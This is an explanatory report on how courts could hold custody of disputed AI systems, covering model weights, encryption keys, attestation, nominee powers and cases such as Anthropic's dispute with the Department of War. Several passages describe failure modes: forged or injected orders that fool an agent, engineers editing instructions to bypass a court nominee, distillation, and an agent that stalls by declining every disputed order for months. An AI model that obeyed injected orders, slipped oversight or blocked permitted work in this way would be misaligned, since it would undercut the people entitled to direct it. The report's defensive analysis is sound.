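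A hash is a short string, computed from a file, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one comma in a million-page log produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The operator can therefore copy the log on the day it files suit, compute the hash and file those 64 characters with the court. If someone produces the log at trial a year later, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one on file.

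The court can put the hash in its public file while a custodian keeps the log, which may contain customers' private conversations. This is safe for a long log but not for a very short record. If the record is just "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches.

A live log keeps growing, so one hash is not enough. Each day, the operator can hash that day's entries together with the previous day's hash. If someone later deletes an instruction from March 3, the hashes for that day and every day after it will no longer match the log.

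None of this proves that the log was accurate or complete when it was first hashed, because the operator could have deleted awkward entries beforehand. A hash also cannot restore a lost file, so the custodian needs a full copy as well. The sooner the operator does all this after the dispute starts, the less time anyone has to alter the log.

### When the court gives it back

A deposit can also go back to the person who made it, as the $6.25 million did in Security Life of Denver v. Hersko, the March 2026 case of the two brothers and the life insurance. The brothers' state court case also covered more than $40 million in other assets, and the federal judge declined to hear the insurer's case, mainly to avoid splitting the dispute between two courts. The insurer argued that the judge should at least wait until the second stage of interpleader. The judge answered that the insurer could ask the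 state court for the same thing, and dismissed the case.

Bressler, which represents the insurer and so is not neutral, believes the judge mostly wanted to avoid dealing with the brothers, whose "tortured litigation history" the ruling mentions. The same week, a federal judge in California also deferred to a state court, in Zions Bancorporation v. RMS Cloud, but paused the case and kept the money. The facts may explain some of the difference, but a depositor can't count on another court doing what the California court did.

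Other interpleader cases have ended early too. In Braid v. Stilley, a 2025 appeal published by FindLaw, a doctor facing several claims under a Texas abortion law had tried to bring the claimants together in a federal court in Chicago. The trial judge dismissed the suit because of the cases already pending in state courts, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. In March 2026, a federal judge in Missouri held that Rule 22 could not be used when the rival claimants all come from the same state, even if the stakeholder comes from another. Bressler calls this ruling an outlier, but if other judges followed it, an out-of-state host facing two Californian boards would lose the route into federal court that Rule 22 seemed to offer.

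When the insurer got its money back, it was roughly where it had started, less its legal costs, with $6.25 million that two brothers both wanted. An AI's host might end up worse off. It would get back the owner's login, and both boards would resume sending it orders, but the system behind the login might have changed. If the host had shut the AI down when it made the deposit, some of the customers would be gone. If it had rented the machines to someone else, it might have nowhere to run the AI. The host would also need to replace the login, because more people would have had a chance to copy it.

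When the host asks to make the deposit, it can also ask the judge to have the custodian keep the login for another two or three weeks if the case ends early, so that someone has time to apply to the other court. The copied records and their hashes should stay where they are, because whichever court decides the dispute will need them.

The host can also choose the court more carefully. Fights over who sits on a company's board usually go to state courts, often Delaware's, and may be well under way before the host hears of them. A host that then files in federal court risks getting the same answer as the insurer in Hersko. It would do better to ask the court already hearing the board dispute to take the keys.

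## Why lodging model weights does not hand over the AI

A host that has given up the owner's login still has the model on its machines, so one of the boards may ask the judge to take the weights as well. The weights seem ideal for deposit because they are very valuable and fit on a small drive.

The weights file contains numbers called parameters. A computer answers a question by turning the text into numbers and combining them with the parameters through many multiplications and additions. The file does nothing by itself, and every copy works as well as the original.

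### Copying a trillion numbers

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can move in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is only 1.56 terabytes, or little more than half a byte per parameter, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). The same link would move it in about 21 minutes, and a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 35 hours.

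凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026) reported that several cloud companies announced support for Kimi K3 as soon as it came out. The founder of a North American startup urged people to download it, saying that nobody could then take it away from him.

Companies that keep their weights secret still have many copies. Every group of machines that serves customers loads a complete set, and there are usually backups and earlier versions saved during training. An operator can make a copied private key useless by moving the tokens it controls, but can't do the same to copied weights, because they work wherever someone has suitable machines.

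### What the court gets

If a cloud host lodges the weights with a court while two boards fight over the company that made them, the host still has the copies it serves customers from, so it has given up no power over the model. Both boards can probably get other copies too. The deposit therefore fails the first two of the five questions unless the host can show that no other copy exists, which is nearly impossible. An inspector may be able to tell from network logs whether a terabyte left the data center, but someone can carry a drive out by hand, and searching every machine the host admits to having reveals nothing about the rest.

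The file of model weights will stay intact, but its price will fall. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, counts AI models among the assets that lose value rapidly as newer ones appear. The court can award the file at the end of the case, but if the boards were fighting over a service with customers, the winner still has to get that service from whoever runs it. The host can't leave the case either, because its machines are still running the service for those customers.

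The deposit is still worth making. It preserves the model if one board deletes it or ruins it with a bad update. It also records which version was in dispute, because developers keep training their models and a year later each board may be describing a different one. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source software security, describes a signing format that would help. It lists every file in the bundle, including the weights and the settings needed to load them, with a hash of each. A digital signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if anyone swaps a file or edits the list. The signature shows who vouched for that version, but not who owns it.

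If neither board is likely to destroy the model and they expect to argue only about versions, the signed list of hashes is enough, so the clerk doesn't need to store a terabyte of weights.

Depositing weights could do much more if nobody was using the model and an escrow agent had the only copy. That might happen with an unreleased model from a startup that has closed, but it won't happen with a model that thousands of customers are using.

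### The parts that are not in the file

A working AI service has several other parts, and a court could store some of them:

| Part | What it does | Can a court store it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Loads the weights, takes in requests and returns answers | Yes, though it needs frequent updates |
| Instructions | Tell the model its role and what it may do for customers | Yes |
| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests and answers, often with separate models | Yes, if the depositor remembers to include them |
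| Tools | Let the AI search, pay, send email or look up orders | Only the code, since outside firms grant the access |
| Stored memory | Keeps earlier conversations and unfinished tasks | Only a copy, which soon goes out of date |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | In principle, at great expense |
| Staff | Repair faults and decide when to update | No |

The hardware alone is a serious obstacle. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3's weights alone would take about 20 of them. Setting up the software takes work too. Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, a guide for companies that run models on protected machines, requires the model provider to supply the program that serves the model to users, startup code, security certificates and health checks. Tinfoil, which sells a service of this kind, warns customers that preparing the weights does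 not give them a server to run the model on.

These parts may also belong to different companies. Cohere's *Security Model* separates four jobs: supplying the machines, providing the software layer that loads the model, supplying the weights and operating the service. If a different company does each job, none of them can deposit the whole service.

A custodian might get the weights running without the original instructions and filters. Customers would then be using a different and possibly more dangerous product.

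### What software escrow suggests

Businesses have long used software escrow against a similar risk. A customer has its supplier lodge a program's source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the program. The customer's programmers then have to build a working program from it. They may find that a library is missing, or that the program only starts after a step that an engineer who has since left never wrote down. The only way to find these problems in time is to build the program from the deposit alone, on a clean machine, while the supplier is still around to fix them.

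There seems to be no independent count of how often lodged code fails in this way. Escrow companies publish high failure rates, but they also sell the tests that find the failures. Court records offer only individual cases. In the Delaware case about emotion-detection technology, the startup never lodged anything, which shows that an escrow agreement can fail long before anyone tries to run the code.

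Baker Donelson recommends escrow for model weights and reports that it is becoming more common as AI suppliers fail. A cautious customer would want the escrow agent to do more than store the file. Every few months, the agent could start the service from the deposit on rented machines and compare its answers to a fixed set of questions with the live service's answers.

### If the company goes bankrupt

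A company with two rival boards may run out of money before the judge decides between them. Someone then has to work out what the company owns, an area of law that Baker Donelson describes as largely uncharted. The first prominent case of the current wave, involving the parent company of the startup Builder.ai, began in Delaware in June 2025. It mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI, so it did little to settle how courts should treat model weights.

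Copyright probably does not protect model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely uncopyrightable, partly because a court could see them as purely functional. That leaves trade secret law, which protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Failing companies often cut their security staff, which makes those steps harder to prove. Depositing the weights on an encrypted drive under seal would be evidence that the company took such steps, but depositing a readable copy that both boards' experts could open freely would be evidence that it did not.

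The company may also be unable to transfer the model. Many firms build theirs by further training a model that they license from someone else, and a licensee generally can't transfer a nonexclusive patent or copyright license without the licensor's consent. Courts disagree about how this rule applies in bankruptcy. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a company reorganizing in bankruptcy cannot keep such a license even for its own use, because it could not have transferred it to anyone else. The First Circuit lets the company keep the license if it actually intends to continue using it. A board could therefore win the weights but have no right to run them. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, the licensor's objection may be weaker, but no court seems to have decided the point.

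Customers face a similar uncertainty when a developer goes bankrupt. If the developer abandons a license, US law lets the customer keep using the licensed intellectual property as long as it keeps paying. Baker Donelson expects this protection to cover weights that qualify as trade secrets, but it may not cover contracts for access to a service, which are all that many AI customers have.

Although a deposit protected the money in the German land-charge case, lodging a drive containing a model with a court would do little to keep the model out of an AI company's bankruptcy. The trustee would find another copy on the company's own servers.

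### Encrypting the weights and lodging the key

If a terabyte of weights is encrypted with a 256-bit key, the court only has to guard the 32-byte key. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so copies of it don't matter.

A model's arithmetic needs full access to its weights, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, so even encrypted weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. If the court locks the decryption key in a safe, no one can restart the AI once it stops. But an ordinary operator who is given the key can copy both it and the readable weights.

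Splitting the key among the two boards and the court's custodian deals with part of this. Any two of them can then rebuild it, as with the cryptocurrency account that needs two of three keys. In a small example of the usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is 1,234. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 166, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times. The first board gets 1,400, the second gets 1,566 and the court's custodian gets 1,732.

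If the judge rules for the first board, that board and the custodian combine their numbers, 1,400 and 1,732. The numbers are two steps apart, so each step is (1,732 − 1,400) ÷ 2 = 166, and the key is 1,400 − 166 = 1,234. One number alone does not reveal the key, because many pairs of key and step would give 1,400. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share does not narrow down the possible keys at all.

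Whoever made the key knows all of it, and so does anyone who has combined two shares. Blockchain Commons, which promotes shared control of keys, wants arrangements in which no party ever has all the key material. A draft extension to DIDComm, a messaging standard, makes a file readable only after a set number of parties approve. For a court, the safest place to create the key and combine the shares would be inside a machine whose operator cannot read its memory.

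### Releasing the key only to approved machines

Machines of this kind are already in use. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, and the hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the computer's operator never has. On Nvidia's current AI chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection covers the weights in the chips' memory and on the links between them, so it lasts while the model is running. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the slowdown from this kind of protection on the previous generation of chips at under 7% for most questions to a language model.

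A protected machine can also prove to someone far away what software it has started, a procedure called attestation. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI on such machines, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which uses attestation to decide who gets the key to a model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, adds some detail. It works roughly as follows:

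1. The model's builder and a custodian sign a manifest, a document that identifies the weights and lists the software that may run them.
2. A protected machine starts up, and its hardware computes a hash of the software. In the similar system that *C8s* (2026) describes, the hash covers everything from the firmware to the program the customer uses.
3. The machine asks a key broker, a service that the custodian runs, for access. The broker sends back a random challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
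4. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, the challenge and a temporary public key. The broker can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The broker checks the signature, the challenge and whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's credentials. It also compares the hash with the list in the manifest.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
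7. The machine has to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and erase the key.

OPAQUE designed this for developers whose customers run models on their own machines, but a court could adapt it. Both boards and the court's custodian could sign the manifest, and the custodian could run the broker, so that neither board could change the approved software alone. The judge could also stop the AI by telling the custodian not to renew, which keeping a drive in a safe would not allow. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the roles similarly. One party decides which machines receive the key, and the firm that runs those machines never sees the weights. That firm can still switch the machines off, so the arrangement does nothing to keep the service running.

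The standard is new, and little public evidence supports it. OPAQUE reported a successful run on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses invented hardware reports and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests check the software's logic but do not verify an AI chip. Pogorelec notes that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one that an attacker made with a signing key stolen from the hardware.

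Siddique also points out that the hash identifies the running software but does not show that it is safe. If the parties approve a program with a function for exporting the weights, that program can still export them, so both boards' engineers would need to read the code before signing.

Anyone who can open the machine is also a danger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers of this hardware gave up resistance to physical attack in return for speed, so users also have to trust whoever guards the building. Researchers disclosed practical physical attacks in 2025, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. A data center owned by one of the rival claimants is therefore a poor place to run a contested model. Even in a neutral data center, an outsider can check the hardware only if the provider allows it, though a judge could order the provider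 to allow it.

### Copies that someone has already decrypted

Encryption protects only the copies that someone encrypted in time. A fired engineer who took home an unencrypted copy last month can run it on any suitable machine without the broker. The best time to set up the scheme is therefore before the first version of a model leaves the machines that trained it. A company that starts after a dispute begins can protect its next version but can do little about the current one.

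A developer might instead build a permission check into the model itself. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone who has the whole file can find a simple check and delete it. The researchers would like to weave the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would be as hard as training the model again, but the practical version they built only uses fingerprints in the model to identify unauthorized use afterwards. Fingerprints would not stop a board from running a forbidden copy, but they could help a judge find out which board had done it.

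### Why nobody can lodge a capability

Even if a court held the only copy of the weights, others could still reproduce much of what the model could do, for example by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A rival who was an ordinary customer for six months before the deposit could have collected millions of answers and would not need the weights to train on them.

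Cheng and colleagues give a formula for how many answers are enough. Under certain assumptions, a copier can match the original to within an average squared error ε, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, after collecting

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers. Here d measures how complicated the family of possible models is, and C is a fixed number. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many answers. For a leading model d would be enormous, so a full copy might cost too much, and the formula also assumes that the copier picks a design capable of matching the original. But a board that only wants an AI to handle refunds can probably manage with far fewer.

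Developers' terms of use usually forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley report that by 2025 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, and they doubt that many are enforceable. A judge who already has both boards in court is in a stronger position and could order them not to distill the model while the case lasts. Customers who are not in the case would be harder to reach.

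Staff also take capabilities with them when they leave. The engineers know which data helped and which expensive experiments failed, so they could build a second model faster than the first. A judge can bar them from using trade secrets, and the co-founder in the Juries.AI case accepted a permanent injunction, but engineers cannot deposit what they remember with a court. Losing key engineers can also reduce the value of the weights they leave behind, and Baker Donelson warns that a model's worth may collapse.

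The same weights can also do more when the people running the model give it better tools and instructions. A model that could only answer questions about invoices in March might be paying them in June, although the weights have not changed. To keep the AI's abilities where they were when the case began, the judge would have to give orders to the people running it.

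## Who may give the AI orders while the case is pending

A judge can't give useful orders to the people who run an AI until someone works out what each of them can do. A board that claims to control the AI may mean that it can tell the AI to send an email, that it can replace the model, or only that it can have the machines switched off. These powers often belong to different people with different logins.

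### Five powers

Suppose a company's AI agent handles refunds. A support manager tells it what to do each day. Two engineers can edit its standing instructions, the text it reads before every conversation. A release manager approves each new version, the finance department sets the daily refund limit, and a cloud host can turn everything off. If two boards both claim control of the company, a judge could transfer some of these powers to a nominee, a person the court names to hold or use them until judgment.

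| Power | What or who carries it | Can a nominee take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| To instruct | Staff logins, and the API keys (passwords for software) that other programs use to send requests | Yes, if the host changes the list of approved senders |
| To change the standing instructions or the weights | Permission to edit the files and use the training machines, plus engineers who know how | The permission, but not the engineers' skill |
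| To deploy | The release manager's approval and the key that signs new versions | Yes |
| To spend | Authority over bank accounts and cards, the cloud billing account, cryptocurrency keys | Yes, and the bank can cap the amounts |
| To stop | The owner's login, the host's administrators, anyone who can cancel the AI's credentials | The nominee can have it too, but the host keeps it |

For changing, deploying and spending, the nominee mostly needs a veto. If the engineers propose a new version and the nominee refuses it, the old version keeps running. A lawyer with some technical help could do this.

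A veto is not enough to govern the agent's instructions, because someone has to tell it what to do about routine problems such as a late shipment. The judge could leave that to the support manager and have the nominee step in only when the boards contradict each other. If that happens every day, the nominee will in effect be managing customer support, and the court may need a neutral operator with experience of the business.

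A judge can easily give others the power to stop the AI, but it is almost impossible to take that power from the host, which can always turn off its own machines. The judge can still order the host not to turn them off without the nominee's agreement, except in emergencies, such as when the AI is sending customers' data to strangers.

The host should secure the owner's login for the nominee first, because anyone who has it can usually restore the other four powers to themselves. It should secure the editing permissions next, because an engineer who can edit the standing instructions can tell the agent to ignore the nominee. If the host starts with the support manager's login, an engineer could undo the change the same afternoon.

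### Depositing control of a domain name

US trademark law has something close to a deposit of control over website addresses, or domain names. A registrar is a firm that registers domain names and records who has each one and which computers direct visitors to the site. Since 1999, a trademark owner who cannot find or sue the person behind an infringing domain name has been able to sue over the name itself.

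Under section 1125(d)(2)(D) of Title 15 of the US Code, a registrar that receives a stamped copy of the complaint must promptly deposit with the court "documents sufficient to establish the court's control and authority" over the registration and use of the domain name. The registrar must not transfer, suspend or modify the name while the case is pending unless the judge orders it to. The website can stay up, because it runs on other machines and the registrar must keep the address working. At the end of the case, the judge can cancel the registration or order the registrar to transfer the name to the trademark owner.

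Section 1114(2)(D) of the same law protects a registrar from damages if it transfers or disables a domain name under a court order, even if the name turns out not to infringe. A court can issue an injunction against the registrar only if the registrar failed to deposit the documents promptly, changed the name without permission or willfully disobeyed an order.

This arrangement does well on the five questions for a deposit. The name keeps its value because visitors can still reach the site, and the court can award exactly what the trademark owner wants. The registrar can't fully leave the dispute, since it has to maintain the record, but it has little to fear from either side. The arrangement is weakest on the first question, because the registrar could still change the record and only the law stops it. Congress seems to have accepted this because registrars are established businesses with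 no interest in who wins.

The registrar's location also limits where a suit can be brought. In Mattel v. Barbie-Club.com (2002), Mattel sued in New York over several web addresses, including captainbarbie.com, whose registrar was in Maryland. Mattel argued that the New York court could hear the case because the court had the registrar's documents. The Second Circuit held that the suit belonged where the registrar or the registry (which runs the master list for a whole ending such as .com) was located. By the same reasoning, a board could not bring a dispute over an AI to a friendly court just by persuading the host to send papers there.

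An AI's host could copy much of this without a new statute. It could file a list of the accounts involved and who has each of the five powers, and agree to change nothing on the list without the judge's permission. It should ask the judge to include protection like the registrar's in the order, because section 1114 does not cover cloud hosts.

The comparison with domain names fails in two ways. Browsers look up a domain name in a shared system that leads back to one official record, but a copy of an AI model runs without looking anything up, so the host's list governs only the copies on the host's machines. The trademark procedure also freezes only the domain name, so the registrant can keep changing the website until judgment. Two boards fighting over an AI are mostly fighting over the equivalent power, which is to give the AI orders from day to day.

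### When nobody has authority to instruct

Sometimes the stakeholder has no orders to follow. Bressler, which represented the insurer in United States Life v. Arvan, describes one such case. US Life had issued four annuities to a physician's pension plan. The physician, who was the plan's sponsor and administrator, died, and nobody could find a successor. The former spouse, the estate and the plan all had possible claims. A divorce order had called for an equal split of the plan's assets, but nobody had obtained the further court order that pension law requires to carry it out.

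US Life secured the appointment of an independent fiduciary, a person with a legal duty to act for the plan. The fiduciary later directed US Life to cash in the annuities and move the proceeds to an account belonging to the plan. On April 7, 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered US Life to do so, discharged it and barred further proceedings against it. Nobody opposed the discharge, and the insurer received $15,000 toward its fees.

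The insurer could have kept the annuities for years, but it lacked a person whose instructions it could safely follow until the appointment provided one. An AI's host would be in the same position if the only owner of a small company died while the company's AI agent was still answering customers. The host could ask a court to appoint someone to give directions before asking the court to store anything.

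A dispute between two rival boards would be harder to handle than Arvan, where the fiduciary filled an empty post, because each board would say that the post was already taken. The fiduciary in Arvan also owed a duty to the plan, which was one of the possible claimants and received the money. A nominee for a contested AI should instead owe a duty to whichever side eventually wins, and the order should say so. The fiduciary only had to decide what to do with four annuities, whereas an AI may need new directions every day.

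### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed in their dispute about whether Anthropic still had any control over the model the Department was using. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Department asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses.

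According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that it had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Department exclude a supplier for fear of sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the label on February 27 and formally adopted it on March 3, under two different statutes. He also wanted Anthropic to keep providing the service for up to six months during the changeover.

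In a memorandum giving the Department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a Department system to change a running model. They said Anthropic could influence how Claude worked for the Department only before deployment.

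Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case on August 27, found it undisputed that once the Department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, see what users asked it, or enforce the contract's restrictions by technical means. The model also could not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, and the Department and outside cloud providers tested every new model before approving it. Of the five powers, the Department's people held the power to instruct Claude, and the Department could decide whether to deploy the next version and when to remove the old one. Anthropic kept the power to make a new version.

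That remaining power came up at the appeals court argument on May 19. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a kill switch. He said it made little difference whether one looked at the current model or the "totally different" one the Department would need three months later. He also pointed out that the model was unpredictable, though Axios noted that this is true of AI models generally.

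The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which Katsas wrote. The majority answered the kill switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". It read the statute to cover manipulation even when the motives are good. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required subversive and deceptive acts.

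Lin set aside one label, and the appeals court upheld the other under a different statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

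Both courts' findings bear on where to deposit control, though neither court was deciding that question. Suppose that in April a judge had ordered Anthropic to give a nominee its power to stop the copies of Claude on classified systems. Even if Anthropic had signed the papers, those copies would have kept running, because the power to stop them had already passed to the Department and the companies hosting them. To stop the copies, the judge would have needed an order against the Department or those companies.

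A court's nominee could, however, have taken over Anthropic's decisions about whether to supply the next version and whether to give permission under the contract. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If both sides had agreed, the nominee could have taken those calls instead. Control over the next release would have given the nominee more lasting influence, but it would have taken months to have an effect.

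If a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can cut off users directly. The US government relied on this in June 2026 when it directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models (discussed in Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anyone drafting an order about an AI should first find out whose machines each copy runs on.

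### What developers tell their models to do

An AI agent, unlike a bank account, can detect that two people are giving it conflicting orders, and its developer may have told it what to do in that case.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution says Claude should normally accept direction from Anthropic, operators (businesses that build services on Claude) and users, with the most trust in Anthropic and the least in users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this chain of authority, for example by stealing its weights or training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

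This rule probably does not apply to two boards suing each other in good faith, since neither is a thief. A more ordinary rule fits better. When an operator's instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should follow the cautious one. If one board allows refunds of up to $500 and the other wants a person to approve anything over $50, Claude should ask a person about a $200 refund. But if the boards tell Claude to pay different suppliers, neither instruction is obviously more cautious.

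A split at Anthropic itself would be worse, because the constitution gives final authority on safety to the company's official decision-making processes, and two rival boards would each claim to be running them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the service, then the user's. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible when one boss has changed her mind, but with two boards of equal rank it would give control to whichever wrote last, and both would have a reason to keep sending new instructions.

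Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the draft would probably not make a disputed payment. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

A passive or cautious AI is most useful in the first hours of a dispute, before anyone has reached a judge, because it is less likely to sell a company's assets on the orders of the wrong board. Over a longer period, caution is a poor substitute for a decision, because if the AI declines every disputed order for six months, a board that wanted nothing to happen gets its way without a hearing.

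### Why the AI's agreement is only a promise

Suppose the judge appoints a nominee, and someone adds a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to obey only the nominee. The agent confirms that it will, and it might do so without fail, but the court still has nothing in its possession.

An engineer who can still edit the agent's instructions can delete the new line about the nominee in a few seconds. Someone with a second copy of the weights can start another agent without that line, which may have the same customers and bank access. In either case the first agent would have broken no promise, and the judge could not hold it in contempt if it had.

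The model may also accept an instruction and then fail to follow it. It might lose track of the instruction during a very long task or abandon it after reading a persuasive message. Developers can test how often this happens, but a good result is only evidence of how the model will probably behave.

The promise is still worth having because it takes effect as soon as someone changes the agent's instructions, days before a custodian could replace every password. If the agent also logs each order it refuses and who sent it, the judge can see which board has been trying to bypass the nominee. The operator and the host can make the same promise in their own names, and unlike the agent, they can be punished for breaking it.

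### Who decides which order is genuine

An AI that obeys only the nominee still has to decide whether an order came from her. An email with her name on it may be a forgery, and a scanned court order is easy to fake. If the AI accepts a forged order, whichever board sent it controls the AI. This risk is a serious objection to relying on the AI at all.

One reply is that recognizing the nominee is a much smaller job than deciding the case. A bank clerk can verify the signature on a check without knowing whether the customer owes the money.

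A better reply is to have a simple program, rather than the model, check the nominee's orders before the agent sees them. She can sign each order with a private key, as the owner of a cryptocurrency account does. For example, she might send "Order 14: no refunds over $500 until Friday." The program checks that the signature matches her public key, that the order has not expired and that it has not already accepted an order 14. The last check stops someone from resending an old order. A message that fails any check never reaches the agent as an instruction.

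The agent will still read emails, web pages and files, and some of them may contain text that looks like an order. OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions inside such material as information with no authority by default. Anthropic tells Claude to treat an approval passed on by an AI that lacks the power to give it as a report that somebody approved, and to check further before doing anything irreversible. Neither rule works every time, so the bank and the host should also guard against forged orders that fool the agent by refusing large payments and new releases unless the nominee has signed for them.

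A valid signature does not always mean that an order comes from someone with authority. If someone steals the nominee's key, the program will accept the thief's orders. If the judge replaces the nominee, the program will keep accepting her signature until somebody removes her public key. An appeal may also change the court's order, or another court may issue a conflicting one, as happened with the two orders over the game studio Intrepid. A person has to read those rulings and update the program. That person should probably work for the host, which can call the court clerk to confirm that an order is real.

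The checking program is also only as safe as the account it runs in. An engineer with permission to edit the agent's instructions could probably edit the program too, or switch it off. The nominee needs to control those permissions before anyone relies on her signature.

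## Keeping services running and depositing the proceeds

After deciding who may give an AI orders, a judge must still decide how much of its work should continue. This question hardly comes up with gold, which is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment. A bar that spends five years in a vault comes out unchanged. A refinery's output is a flow, an amount produced over time, so a refinery that stands idle for a year never makes that year's gasoline. Switching off an AI that answers 3,000 customers a day likewise leaves 90,000 requests unanswered in a month, and most of those customers can't wait for a judgment.

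### Venezuela's gold and its refineries

Courts have had to deal with both a fixed pool of assets and a continuing stream of income in the same political dispute. From January 2019, Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó each claimed to be president of Venezuela. Each appointed people to run the country's assets abroad, so the central bank and the state oil company each had two boards.

Two rival boards of the Central Bank of Venezuela fought in London over gold and cash. According to the UK Supreme Court's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), the Bank of England held gold worth about $1.95 billion, and Deutsche Bank owed about $120 million from a gold swap, a contract that exchanges gold for cash. The central question was which board could give the banks instructions, just as two boards fighting over an AI would need to know which of them could instruct it.

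In May 2019 Deutsche Bank asked the court to appoint receivers to hold and manage the swap money, then paid it to them (High Court of England and Wales, *Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela*, 2022). It no longer had to guess whom to pay. The Bank of England instead kept the gold, and a year later Maduro's board sued it for refusing to follow the board's instructions. A cloud host that ignores one board's orders without going to court could also be sued.

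The UK had recognized Guaidó as interim president in February 2019, and the Supreme Court held that judges had to accept that recognition. In July 2022, the High Court ruled that Maduro could not control the gold (JURIST, *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold*, 2022). Maduro's side had relied on judgments from Venezuela's highest court. *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to recognize those judgments in June 2023, because British courts must follow their government's position on who governs a foreign state. At that point the receivers still had the $120 million and were to keep it until a related arbitration ended (Court of Appeal of England and Wales, *Deutsche Bank AG*, 2023).

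The gold stayed where it was even after these rulings. bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief* puts its value at roughly $3.6 billion by January 2026, about 85% more than in 2020, an increase that required no work.

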